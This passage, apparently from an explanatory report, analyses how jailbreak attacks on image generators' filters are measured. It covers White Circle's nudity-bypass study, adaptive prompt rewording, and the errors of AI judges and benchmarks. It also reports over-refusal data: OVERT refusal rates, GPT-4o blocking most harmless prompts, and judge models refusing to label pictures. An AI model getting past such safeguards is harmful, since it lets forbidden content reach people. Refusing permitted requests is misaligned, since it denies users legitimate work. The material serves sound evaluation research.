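A judge's recall can also vary between services. NudeNet found 55% of the violations on Leonardo.ai, whose filters White Circle's software got past far more often. Strong filters presumably stop the obvious violations, leaving the kind a simple detector misses. The paper's introduction gives NudeNet's recall on well-defended services as 4% to 8%, but its table ranges from 5% on Nano Banana 2 to 24% on GPT-Image-2.

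Replacing an old detector with a recent AI model doesn't guarantee reliable labels. On 582 labelled pictures, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut its recall from 0.84 to 0.39 and raised its precision from 0.70 to 0.95. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and larger model, caught only 30% of violations at a threshold of 0.7. GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 of the pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned no usable verdict on 261. A tester who drops such pictures without reporting it could be leaving out the worst ones.

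White Circle's software also searched for pictures that Gemini would score highly, so it may have found some that Gemini misjudged along with real violations. To check this, Kharlapenko and colleagues used six other AI judges, which agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of the 582 pictures. Human confirmation is the better safeguard, and on DALL·E 3 it cut the second-stage rate nearly in half.

### Correcting a measured rate

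A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate it produces. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives the violations that the judge caught, and dividing by recall allows for the ones it missed:

true rate = flagged share × precision / recall

If NudeNet flags 1% of a batch of DALL·E 3 pictures, and its precision is 0.67 and its recall 0.08, the true rate is about 8%. This correction magnifies any uncertainty in the recall, which is based on 4 pictures out of 53. The 95% interval for that recall is 3% to 18%, so the corrected rate could range from about 4% to 23%.

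The other form of the correction uses sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of harmless pictures that the judge leaves alone (1 minus the false-positive rate). It comes from rearranging the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues for measured ASR:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

NudeNet's sensitivity is 0.075. Its specificity is 0.985, because it wrongly flagged 2 of the 136 harmless pictures. For the same batch, the formula gives −0.005 / 0.060, or about −8%. A negative rate is impossible, and the sensible reading is that false alarms could account for every flag, because a judge that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless pictures would flag more than 1% of a batch with no violations.

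The same judge and the same flagged share can therefore give an estimate of either 8% or zero. The estimates differ because the 8% relies on a precision of 0.67, which White Circle measured on a set where 28% of the pictures were violations. Precision falls as violations become rarer, so the 8% holds only if the batch has about the same share of violations as the labelled set.

Gemini's results on three services show the effect in real data, again with false-positive rates worked out from the published figures.

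| Service | Share of labelled pictures in violation | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 55% | 0.84 | 0.86 | about 20% |
| DALL·E 3 | 30% | 0.59 | 0.77 | about 23% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 16% | 0.48 | 0.85 | about 18% |

As violations become rarer, precision drops from 0.84 to 0.48, while recall and the false-positive rate stay within a fairly narrow range. Testers therefore usually carry recall and the false-positive rate over from one test set to another, but measure precision again each time. Even recall can fall sharply on a different kind of image, as NudeNet's results on Leonardo.ai and DALL·E 3 show.

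For its main nudity set, White Circle deliberately included extra pictures that Gemini had scored 0.7 or higher. This doesn't bias precision, which is calculated only from flagged pictures. It does make recall and the false-positive rate too high, because correctly and wrongly flagged pictures are both overrepresented. Weighting each picture to account for how heavily its score band was sampled would correct both rates, but Kharlapenko and colleagues don't publish the shares needed to calculate the weights.

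The correction for judge errors should cover only attempts that produced a picture, because the judge has nothing to misclassify when a filter blocks an attempt. In an invented test, 1,000 attempts yield 300 pictures, and the judge flags 60 of them. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 13%, the true rate among the pictures is (0.20 − 0.13) / (0.70 − 0.13), or about 12%. That is about 37 pictures, for an ASR of 3.7% instead of the raw 6%. Applying the formula to all 1,000 attempts would give a negative number.

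White Circle uses only half of the first correction for its other categories, where checking every flagged picture would take too long. It multiplies Gemini's ASR by the precision on a labelled sample but doesn't divide by recall. The table gives these estimates, except for the DALL·E 3 self-injury figure, which people checked in full.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
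| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Most of these figures are well above those for nudity, so the "13%" in the headlines is far from the worst result in the paper. They are also less certain. On DALL·E 3, Gemini counted 21.4% of the suicide prompts as successes, and the published correction for its precision of 0.47 lowers that to 10.1%. But Gemini's recall for suicide was only 0.37, and dividing by that as well gives 27%, which is higher than the uncorrected figure. The 27% is uncertain because the labelled sample contained just 19 violations, but there's a fair chance that the published correction moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

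### What happened to earlier results

White Circle reran several earlier attack methods and rescored their output with its own judge, Gemini. For one method, the original judge counted every attempt as a success and Gemini counted none. For another, successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to 5. A third method, RPG-RT, had a published attack success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. In White Circle's rerun, NudeNet counted successes on 17 of 33 prompts (52%), while Gemini counted 3 successful images out of 990 (0.3%).

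Part of that last drop comes from a change of denominator. RPG-RT had 30 tries at each prompt, and a prompt counted if any try succeeded, whereas the 0.3% is a share of all the pictures. The three successful pictures came from at most three prompts, so the comparable per-prompt rate is at most 9%, still far below 52%.

These methods use the judge's verdicts to improve their prompts, so they end up producing pictures that the judge wrongly labels as violations. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary pictures will therefore understate how often the judge errs on the pictures these methods produce.

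Some drops in attack success come from the change of target, not from bad judging. Three other methods succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts against open-weight models when White Circle reproduced them, and on none against DALL·E 3, whether the method's own judge or a person did the scoring. A filter's threshold can also change the success rate. In White Circle's own test system, one attack succeeded on 13% of pictures with a loose output filter and on none after the team tightened the threshold, with the generator unchanged.

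The near-zero results are better evidence about today's services than about the original papers. OpenAI may have blocked the old prompts after the original researchers used them. Kharlapenko and colleagues call their reproductions "best effort", and some of the original code and prompts were unavailable. They also had a reason to want the older methods to do badly, because that makes their own method look better.

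### The retest of newer models

After OpenAI and Google released new image models, White Circle tested those too. EURweb reports that Nano Banana 2.1 failed on 20.7% of attempts, up from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed on 7.8%, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. In OpenAI's own fixed test of sexual content, the unsafe-shown rate fell from 2.07% for GPT-Image-2 to 1.04% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare.

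The two tests' results are roughly consistent for the older model. White Circle allowed three pictures per prompt, which can at most triple the rate, so its 3.3% corresponds to a single-picture rate between 1.1% and 3.3%. OpenAI's 2.07% falls inside that range. For Flare, the newer model, the same calculation gives 2.6% to 7.8%, well above OpenAI's 1.04%. The results therefore conflict on whether OpenAI's safeguards got better or worse.

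OpenAI's improvement is weak evidence because the implied failure count fell only from 4 to 2 out of 193 prompts. The 95% intervals, 0.8% to 5.2% and 0.3% to 3.7%, overlap heavily. White Circle's increase is harder to attribute to chance. If each rate came from the full 500 prompts, the intervals would be about 2.0% to 5.1% for GPT-Image-2 and 5.8% to 10.5% for Flare. The true intervals would be wider, since prompts built on the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. Kharlapenko and colleagues give no intervals or exact prompt counts for their production results.

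Repeated runs give a rough measure of how much scores vary by chance. The same software scored between about 3.7% and 5.6% against White Circle's own test system, with budgets from 2,500 to 10,000 requests. Variation of that size could not easily explain the difference between 3.3% and 7.8%.

A difference between the judges could explain much of the gap for Flare. OpenAI's judge would need a recall of about 40% or less to explain all of it, after allowing for the three pictures. This is possible, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower recall than that on White Circle's pictures, but OpenAI doesn't publish its judge's recall. However, a judge that misses the same share of violations on both models would not reverse the trend.

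The difference in categories probably doesn't help explain the gap. White Circle counted only explicit female nudity and treated borderline pictures as harmless. OpenAI's sexual-content category is presumably wider, which would tend to raise its failure rate.

Adaptive testing is a more likely explanation for the trend. White Circle tested GPT-Image-2 with 2,048 prompts published by earlier researchers, and none got through. Its adaptive software got past the same model on 3.3% of prompts. If OpenAI has been repairing the failures that its own fixed list exposes, an adaptive attacker can still exploit the remaining weaknesses.

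But an adaptive rate also depends on the attacker's budget and starting knowledge. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that approaches discovered on one service can help start a search on another. If the retest began with approaches from the first study, the attacker was better prepared for Flare than for GPT-Image-2. White Circle could test this by running the prompts that worked on each model against the other.

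The two tests may not have covered the same product either. According to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), White Circle sent its requests through a public API, which developers use to connect their software to a model. These requests may not pass through the chat model that can refuse requests in ChatGPT.

The older figures of 3.3% and 9.5% count only successes that people confirmed, but the retest's figures may not. For the retest, EURweb mentions only criteria that White Circle had calibrated against human reviewers. If the new figures are Gemini's raw scores, the right comparisons are 5.1% and 15.8%, and the increases shrink to about half for OpenAI and a third for Google.

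White Circle suggests two possible reasons the newer models did worse, which Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* describes as unproven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put capability ahead of safeguards. OpenAI and Google could narrow this down by checking which layer let each picture through. If the output filter's recall stayed the same while the generator produced more forbidden pictures, that would support the first explanation.

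### White Circle's interests and the companies' silence

White Circle has a commercial stake in the result, since a high failure rate brings it publicity. Its founder, Denis Shilov, became known in 2024 for a method of getting past the filters of several AI models at once. He now argues that governments should require independent testing, which would create work for firms like his.

To its credit, the study made several choices that lowered its numbers. It didn't count borderline pictures as successes, and its headline used the confirmed 13% although Gemini's score was 24%. The paper also publishes enough about its judge for readers to find the judge's weaknesses.

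The labelling is a bigger concern than the funding. The people who decided which pictures were explicit came from the team that built the attack, and Kharlapenko and colleagues don't state whether the labellers knew which service or method had produced each picture. If they did, they could have unintentionally judged White Circle's attack more generously than a rival's. Kappa was around 0.5, which indicates only moderate agreement, so this could have happened on many pictures.

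Neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions from the technology site Ars Technica about the results, according to Watson. Infobae reports that White Circle shared its findings with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. OpenAI's and Google's silence neither supports nor undermines the results, though only they could compare White Circle's requests with their own filter logs.

Dmitrii Kharlapenko, the paper's first author, told reporters that the field has no agreed minimum standards for such tests. White Circle plans to release its testing software and its criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but not the successful prompts or the unsafe pictures. Other researchers could then rerun the test, but they couldn't relabel the original pictures. An independent auditor could relabel them in confidence, using labellers who don't know which model made each picture.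 A few hundred pictures would be enough to show whether the 13% depends on who did the labelling.

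## Research benchmarks for jailbreaking image generators

Academic benchmarks collect prompts like the 2,048 that White Circle published, none of which got a forbidden picture out of GPT-Image-2. A benchmark is a public set of test items with scoring rules, so that anyone can run the same test on another model or filter. Jin, Weng and colleagues presented *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for image generators, at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. Researchers in Tianjin released *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the source of the keyword list described earlier, in the same year. Both teams mainly tested Stable Diffusion and other open-weight generators, with filters that anyone can download or rent.

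### Choosing and labelling the prompts

Jin and colleagues started with 8,797 prompts from earlier datasets and websites. Five people labelled each prompt separately. Each prompt received the majority label, and the five discussed any prompt without a majority. They judged 36.8% of the supposedly harmful prompts to be safe or irrelevant.

The largest source was I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that researchers often use to test image safety. The annotators found 36.3% of it harmless or irrelevant and put another 35.1% under copyright, a category that I2P doesn't have. In I2P, 17.7% of the prompts are labeled sexual, but the annotators classed 2.6% that way. Running a filter on all of I2P and counting every unblocked prompt as a miss would therefore record many correct decisions as failures.

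The benchmark has 3,750 harmful prompts in nine categories, 2,000 attack prompts from an earlier paper, and 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB, a record of real requests to Stable Diffusion.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* started with 12,251 prompts, some from existing datasets and some that GPT-4o wrote from pictures of Disney and Pokémon characters or company logos. It used GPT-4o to reword most of them for clarity, then removed near-duplicates and any prompt from which two open-weight models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, had failed to draw the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories.

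This selection makes the prompts effective, but it also affects the comparison between generators. Stable Diffusion 3 produced a risky picture for 92.3% of prompts, the highest share, and the team concluded that more capable models are riskier. Part of that score comes from using the model to choose the prompts. HiDream, which was not used in the selection, reached 90.3%, so the conclusion may still be right.

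The team's definition of "risky" is much broader than the definitions in most company policies. "Bloody content" covers any picture with blood in it, including medical ones, so the *Macbeth* poster would count as a violation. "Political figures" covers any picture of a political leader, and its keyword list includes Abraham Lincoln.

### What each filter let through

The Tianjin team tested the filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and generated two images per prompt. A prompt succeeded if an AI judge found the risky content in either image. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded with each filter running and no attack applied.

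| Prompts | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Image classifier | Q16 (image classifier) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 14 subcategories | 79.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 8.9 |
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 81.6 | 36.5 | 18.1 |
| Bloody content | 67.6 | 11.6 | 26.1 | 67.0 | 18.0 | 11.2 |
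| Company logos | 73.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 75.7 | 17.7 |

The filters are specialised, so each image classifier's average mostly reflects how many of the 14 subcategories suit it. The first image classifier stopped most of the pornography and almost nothing else, while Q16 did well on blood and badly on pornography. Neither did much about logos, which they weren't built to detect.

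Some of the published figures can't be right. The team reports an average of 17.0% for the text classifier, but its 14 subcategories average 24.7%, and 17.0% is the figure for the last subcategory. On weapons, all four filters together let through more than the text classifier did alone, which is impossible if the combination blocks whatever any one of them blocks.

A second set of averages comes from a sample of 700 prompts, 50 from each subcategory. With no attack, 2% of these prompts succeeded against the keyword list, 19% against the text classifier, 67% against the image classifier and 47% against Q16. The success rate against the keyword list was 11.9% in the main test, and the difference is far too large to be sampling error. The team also reports that its list matches 99.8% of the prompts about political figures, so at most 0.2% of them should succeed, but the table gives 17.8%. Perhaps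 the team used a shorter list for the main test.

Either way, the keyword list has the best average of the four filters, but it had a large advantage because the team built it from the benchmark's own prompts. They extracted frequent words and added every politician, company and cartoon character named in the prompts. The test therefore measures how well the list fits the prompts it came from. The list also includes "store", "bag", "dark", "cash" and "power", so it would block a florist's request for a picture of her store. The team ran the filters only on risky prompts, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with the 2%.

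The keyword list also no longer performed best once the team attacked the filters. The most successful of five attack methods against each filter worked on 64% of prompts for the keyword list, 52% for the text classifier, 58% for Q16 and 79% for the image classifier. All four filters together let through almost nothing in the sample without an attack, but 25% of prompts got past them with one.

### Harmless prompts in JailbreakDiffBench

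Jin and colleagues did test harmless prompts. In the table below, recall is calculated on the 5,750 harmful and attack prompts, and the false-positive rate on the 10,000 harmless ones. The last column applies the two rates to the invented service from earlier, where 0.5% of requests are forbidden.

| Prompt filter | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC | Precision on the invented service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
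| Keyword list | 15.6% | 1.55% | 0.57 | 5% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 0.92 | 3% |
| Google's moderation tool | 75.9% | 9.6% | 0.91 | 4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.8% | 0.14% | 0.93 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 0.85 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 0.68 | 0.8% |

GPT-4o had the highest recall but also blocked more than half of the harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that received a million harmless requests would wrongly block about 545,000 of them.

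GPT-4o's instructions probably explain some of its false positives on prompts. Jin and colleagues told it to flag references to famous people and copyrighted work, and Stable Diffusion users often name artists in their prompts. When GPT-4o checked pictures instead, its instructions left out copyright, and it wrongly flagged only 2.9% of the harmless ones while catching 86.4% of the harmful ones. Adding examples to the instructions for checking prompts cut its false-positive rate to 28.7% but lowered recall by about four points.

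AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. It doesn't depend on a threshold. OpenAI's moderation tool has the best AUROC in the table but misses more than half of the harmful prompts because the threshold in this test was high. Ranking the tools by recall alone puts it near the bottom, even though any customer can change the threshold.

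Jin and colleagues write that the keyword list produces many false positives and many misses. Their results support only the claim about misses, since the list's false-positive rate of 1.55% is one of the lower rates in the test. Unlike the Tianjin list, this one blocks few prompts, whether harmful or harmless, so results for one list don't predict results for the other.

The harmless prompts were also fairly easy to classify. According to its supplement, *JailbreakDiffBench* used the DiffusionDB prompts with the most benign scores (2,000 of them, although the main paper reports 10,000). This selection leaves out most of the battle scenes and bloody daggers, which filters are most likely to block wrongly. The false-positive rates would presumably be higher on requests like the theatre group's.

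### What researchers count as a success

Jin and colleagues ran five earlier attack methods on 400 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, a public classifier as the output filter and GPT-4o as the judge. They report three success rates. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that get past both filters. For the attack success rate (ASR), GPT-4o must also judge the image harmful. For the human-verified ASR, people must agree with GPT-4o's judgment.

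On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one method had a bypass rate of 57% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.25%. Of its 400 prompts, 228 got past the filters, GPT-4o judged 33 of the resulting pictures harmful, and people confirmed 32. A second method got only 28 prompts past the filters, but GPT-4o judged all 28 pictures harmful and people confirmed 27. The first method looks eight times as strong as the second by bypass rate, but their ASRs are too close to tell apart, with 95% intervals of about 6% to 11% and 5% to 10%.

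Human verification can only lower the ASR here, because a picture that GPT-4o wrongly cleared doesn't count even if people would have called it harmful. Jin and colleagues' formal definition of a jailbreak also requires the picture to match the original request, but their ASR formula leaves this out. An attack would still count as successful if the attacker asked for one forbidden thing and got another.

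Other researchers add a number to ASR. ASR-1 normally means one picture per prompt, ASR-4 counts a prompt as a success if any of four pictures succeeds, and ASR-N does the same with N pictures. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, report a bypass rate, an ASR-1 and an ASR-4 for each attack, and give both ASRs for each of two automated judges. In one row of their results, the ASR-4 is 12.0% and the ASR-1 is 13.3%. ASR-4 can't be lower than ASR-1 if the four pictures include the one used for ASR-1, so they may have generated the two batches separately.

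| Test | Pictures per prompt | Who decides that a picture is a success |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, bypass rate | 1 | nobody, since passing the filters is enough |
| Jin and colleagues, ASR | 1 | GPT-4o |
| Jin and colleagues, human-verified ASR | 1 | GPT-4o and people, who must agree |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | 2 | a small AI model that knows what to look for in each picture |
| White Circle, main nudity test | 3 | Gemini, then people |
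| Li and colleagues, ASR-1 and ASR-4 | 1 and 4 | either of two image classifiers |

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The number of pictures matters because every extra picture is another chance to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each picture has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one does is 5.9% with three pictures and 18.3% with ten, even though the filter is equally good in both cases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same calculation to show that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. They warn that the calculation may not hold when requests differ in difficulty.

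In a hypothetical test, 2% of all images break the rules. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one such image for three ways of spreading these images across the prompts.

| Pictures per prompt | Every prompt fails 2% of the time | A tenth of prompts fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% of prompts always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
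| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The first column gives the highest success rate someone could reach by only repeating the same requests. The more the failures are concentrated in certain prompts, the less each repeat adds. For standard-mode Images 2.0, OpenAI's 0.87% could rise to at most about 8% over ten pictures per prompt.

Attempts can be far from independent. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method had an ASR-1 of 42.7%. If attempts were independent, the ASR-4 would have been 89%, but they measured 50%. This is partly because only 75.3% of their prompts passed the prompt filter, and a filter that always treats the same words the same way will block the rest on every attempt. Even allowing for the blocked prompts, independence would have put the ASR-4 at about 73%, so some of the prompts that passed must work nearly always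 and others hardly ever.

The formula's estimate can also be too low. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, as in White Circle's test. Suspending accounts after several blocks would lower the attacker's chances relative to the estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues studied text models, not image generators, but their results show how much a test can miss if it tries each request only once. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight language model, with no attack applied. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and a cruder judge that only checked for refusal phrases found one for all 50. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% figure is certainly too high. Still, a system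 that refuses every request once may answer some of them if a user keeps asking.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) use rates that measure different things. If 65% of patients on a new drug survived for two years and 40% on an old drug survived for three, this would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because the survival periods differ. In their view, researchers make the same mistake when they compare an ASR from one attempt with an ASR from the best of many attempts.

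They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester must specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals the test draws on, what the attacker knows and what resources they have, and how to combine the results of several attempts into one. They argue that ASRs can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each test measures its own probability accurately. Confidence intervals don't help with either condition, since they only describe sampling error.

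Attack success rates from different tests are often not comparable. In the Tianjin test, 8.9% of prompts got past all four filters, against OpenAI's 0.87% for Images 2.0, but this does not show that OpenAI's filters are ten times better. The Tianjin test generated two pictures per prompt, used only prompts known to work on open models, and counted any picture with blood in it as a success. Without filters, 79% of its prompts succeeded, while 22% of OpenAI's pictures broke the rules. Dividing each filtered rate by its unfiltered rate gives 11% for the Tianjin test and 3.9% for OpenAI, and the two tests still define a violation differently.

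Using the same test prompts isn't enough to make attack success rates comparable either. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one attack on a text model led another by 32 percentage points when each ran in its original form, which allowed the first up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both could produce at most five, the first trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so they can't say how much of the reversal came from the number of answers. The choice of judge made an even larger difference, with one attack scoring 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another on the same requests.

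Chouldechova and colleagues don't ask laboratories to run identical tests. A tester who draws four pictures per prompt could publish the result for each picture, so that readers could work out both the ASR-1 and the ASR-4. That would remove one difference between tests with almost no extra work. Differences in policy are harder to remove, because two companies that forbid different things have a common failure rate to estimate only on content that both forbid.

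### Old models and public prompts

Even a well-run benchmark of this kind is poor evidence about the products people use today. The Tianjin team tested its filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which often fails to draw what a harmful prompt asks for, making weak filters look better than they are. The image classifier blocked no logos, yet only 73.7% of the logo prompts succeeded, because the model failed to draw the rest. Stable Diffusion 3 draws the logo for 98.2% of the same prompts, so the same filter would have scored much worse with that model.

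Jin and colleagues tested moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which may not be the filters that protect those companies' own image services. They left the more advanced closed image generators to future work.

Public prompts can make current products look safer than they are, because developers may have tuned their filters to them, even if only through prompts that ended up in the training data. The 2,000 attack prompts in *JailbreakDiffBench* already look easy to detect, for this reason or another. One text classifier, DistilBERT Text Checker, caught more than 95% of them but only 23% of the plain requests for illegal content. Its overall recall is 63%, which falls to about 46% without the attack prompts. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate for jailbreaks with a filter that misses most ordinary harmful requests.

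Benchmark builders could slow this down by keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly, but outsiders would then have to trust the builders' labels, and the relabelling of I2P shows how inaccurate labels can be. For now, the results are most useful to people choosing a filter for an open-weight generator they host, because they can run the same filter at the same threshold as the benchmark. They would still need to test the filter on their own users' harmless requests.

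## Tests of harmless requests that filters refuse

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe *OVERT* as the first large-scale test of over-refusal in image generators. It has 4,600 prompts that sound risky but ask for harmless pictures. One describes a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, much like the theatre group's poster. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. OpenAI published its own over-refusal score the same year, but its later system cards don't include a comparable one.

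### Writing prompts that only sound risky

Cheng and colleagues selected harmless questions that chat models might refuse from WildGuardMix, a collection of AI-written questions for such models. GPT-4o sorted these into nine categories. For seven of them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into requests for pictures, so a question about James Bond's driving licence became a request for his driving record. In the other two categories, violence and discrimination, the questions were too mild to cause refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts.

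Gemini then labelled every prompt as harmless or harmful, and the team removed the harmful prompts and near-duplicates. Finally, they sent each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open-weight model, and kept those it refused often enough.

Two members of the team checked Gemini's labels on 100 prompts per category. They agreed with all of its "harmless" labels in four categories and with at least 92.6% in the others. The remaining errors matter where refusals are rare. DALL·E 3 refused 9% or 10% of the self-harm prompts, depending on how the team accessed it, and if 7% of those prompts were harmful, most of the refusals could have been correct. The team also did this check before the Chameleon step, which favours prompts that a cautious model tends to reject and may have raised the share of harmful prompts.

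Chameleon apparently had to refuse an illegal-activities prompt all eight times for it to be included, but only once for a self-harm or sexual content prompt. A system's refusal rate for illegal activities is therefore high partly because the prompts are harder, so comparing systems within a category is safer than comparing categories.

### Refusal rates for five systems

The team sampled 200 prompts per category and sent them to five systems, but used fewer for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which they tested by hand. They counted a response as a refusal if the system returned no image or a blacked-out one. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each system refused.

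| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Public information on organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
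| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |

DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the prompts through the API and 51.7% through ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters for the general public. The difference could also come from refusals by the chat model itself. An over-refusal rate for DALL·E 3 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test used the API or ChatGPT.

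Settings also affect the results. FLUX1.1 Pro ran at its strictest setting, so its 86.5% for violence is probably close to the worst a customer would see. DALL·E 3 normally rewords prompts, but the team told it not to.

Outside testers often have to guess what counts as a refusal. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana returned no specific error code for filtered content. The paper counted the model's "unknown" error as a refusal, after a manual check showed that it appeared for prompts that other models' filters had blocked. Any technical fault that returned the same error would inflate the refusal rate.

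### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Gemini also rewrote the harmless prompts as harmful ones to test safety, turning the *Macbeth* scene into a photograph of a murder. An outcome counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three AI judges rated the picture harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
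| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, where 1 would mean the systems fall in the same order on both measures. They call this a fundamental trade-off. The correlation presumably comes from 20 points, one for each system in each of four groups of categories. The five averages above give a correlation of 0.7, or 0.4 without Stable Diffusion.

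DALL·E 3 through the API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also had more safe outcomes, so the systems must differ in more than their thresholds.

FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. ChatGPT also refused more of the harmless prompts, 74% against 67%. With about 100 prompts of each kind, ChatGPT's gap could be chance, but FLUX's is too large for that. One of the refused prompts was a video-game scene about heroin smuggling, and its realistic counterpart was not refused.

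Most figures for newer generators come from tests of something else. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of those about race. GPT-Image-2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. Some prompts may invite stereotypes, so not every refusal was necessarily a mistake, but Nano Banana 2 also refused neutral requests on all three tries, including one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh.

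*FVH-Bench* (2026) tested the same two models on requests for pictures that somebody could use to do harm. Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99% of them and GPT-Image-2 refused 5.38%. The prompt sets differ, but a model that refuses many harmless requests doesn't necessarily refuse many harmful ones.

### Three harmless test sets for one filter

Testers use three kinds of harmless test set. Ordinary traffic is a sample of what users send, or a stand-in for it. Borderline prompts contain risky words but ask for harmless pictures. Near-line pictures, such as swimwear, medical drawings and classical nudes, resemble what the policy forbids but are allowed. OVERT uses borderline prompts, so its averages don't mean that ChatGPT refused half of what people asked for.

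In an invented example, a service receives a million harmless requests.

| Kind of harmless request | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly ordinary | 980,000 | 490 | 0.05% |
| Near-line pictures | 15,000 | 1,200 | 8% |
| Borderline prompts | 5,000 | 1,750 | 35% |
| All harmless traffic | 1,000,000 | 3,440 | 0.34% |

The developer can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.34%. A researcher with a set like OVERT would report 35%, and a museum testing its own collection would find 8%. About 86% of the wrongful refusals fall on 2% of the requests, so an illustrator of crime novels would be wrongly refused far more often than most users.

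A sample of ordinary traffic is the right basis for estimating how many mistakes the service makes each week. It works poorly for comparing two versions of a filter, because 1,000 requests would include only three or four refusals. Borderline prompts reveal differences with far fewer requests, but the refusal rate on them can't be multiplied by the service's total traffic to estimate weekly mistakes.

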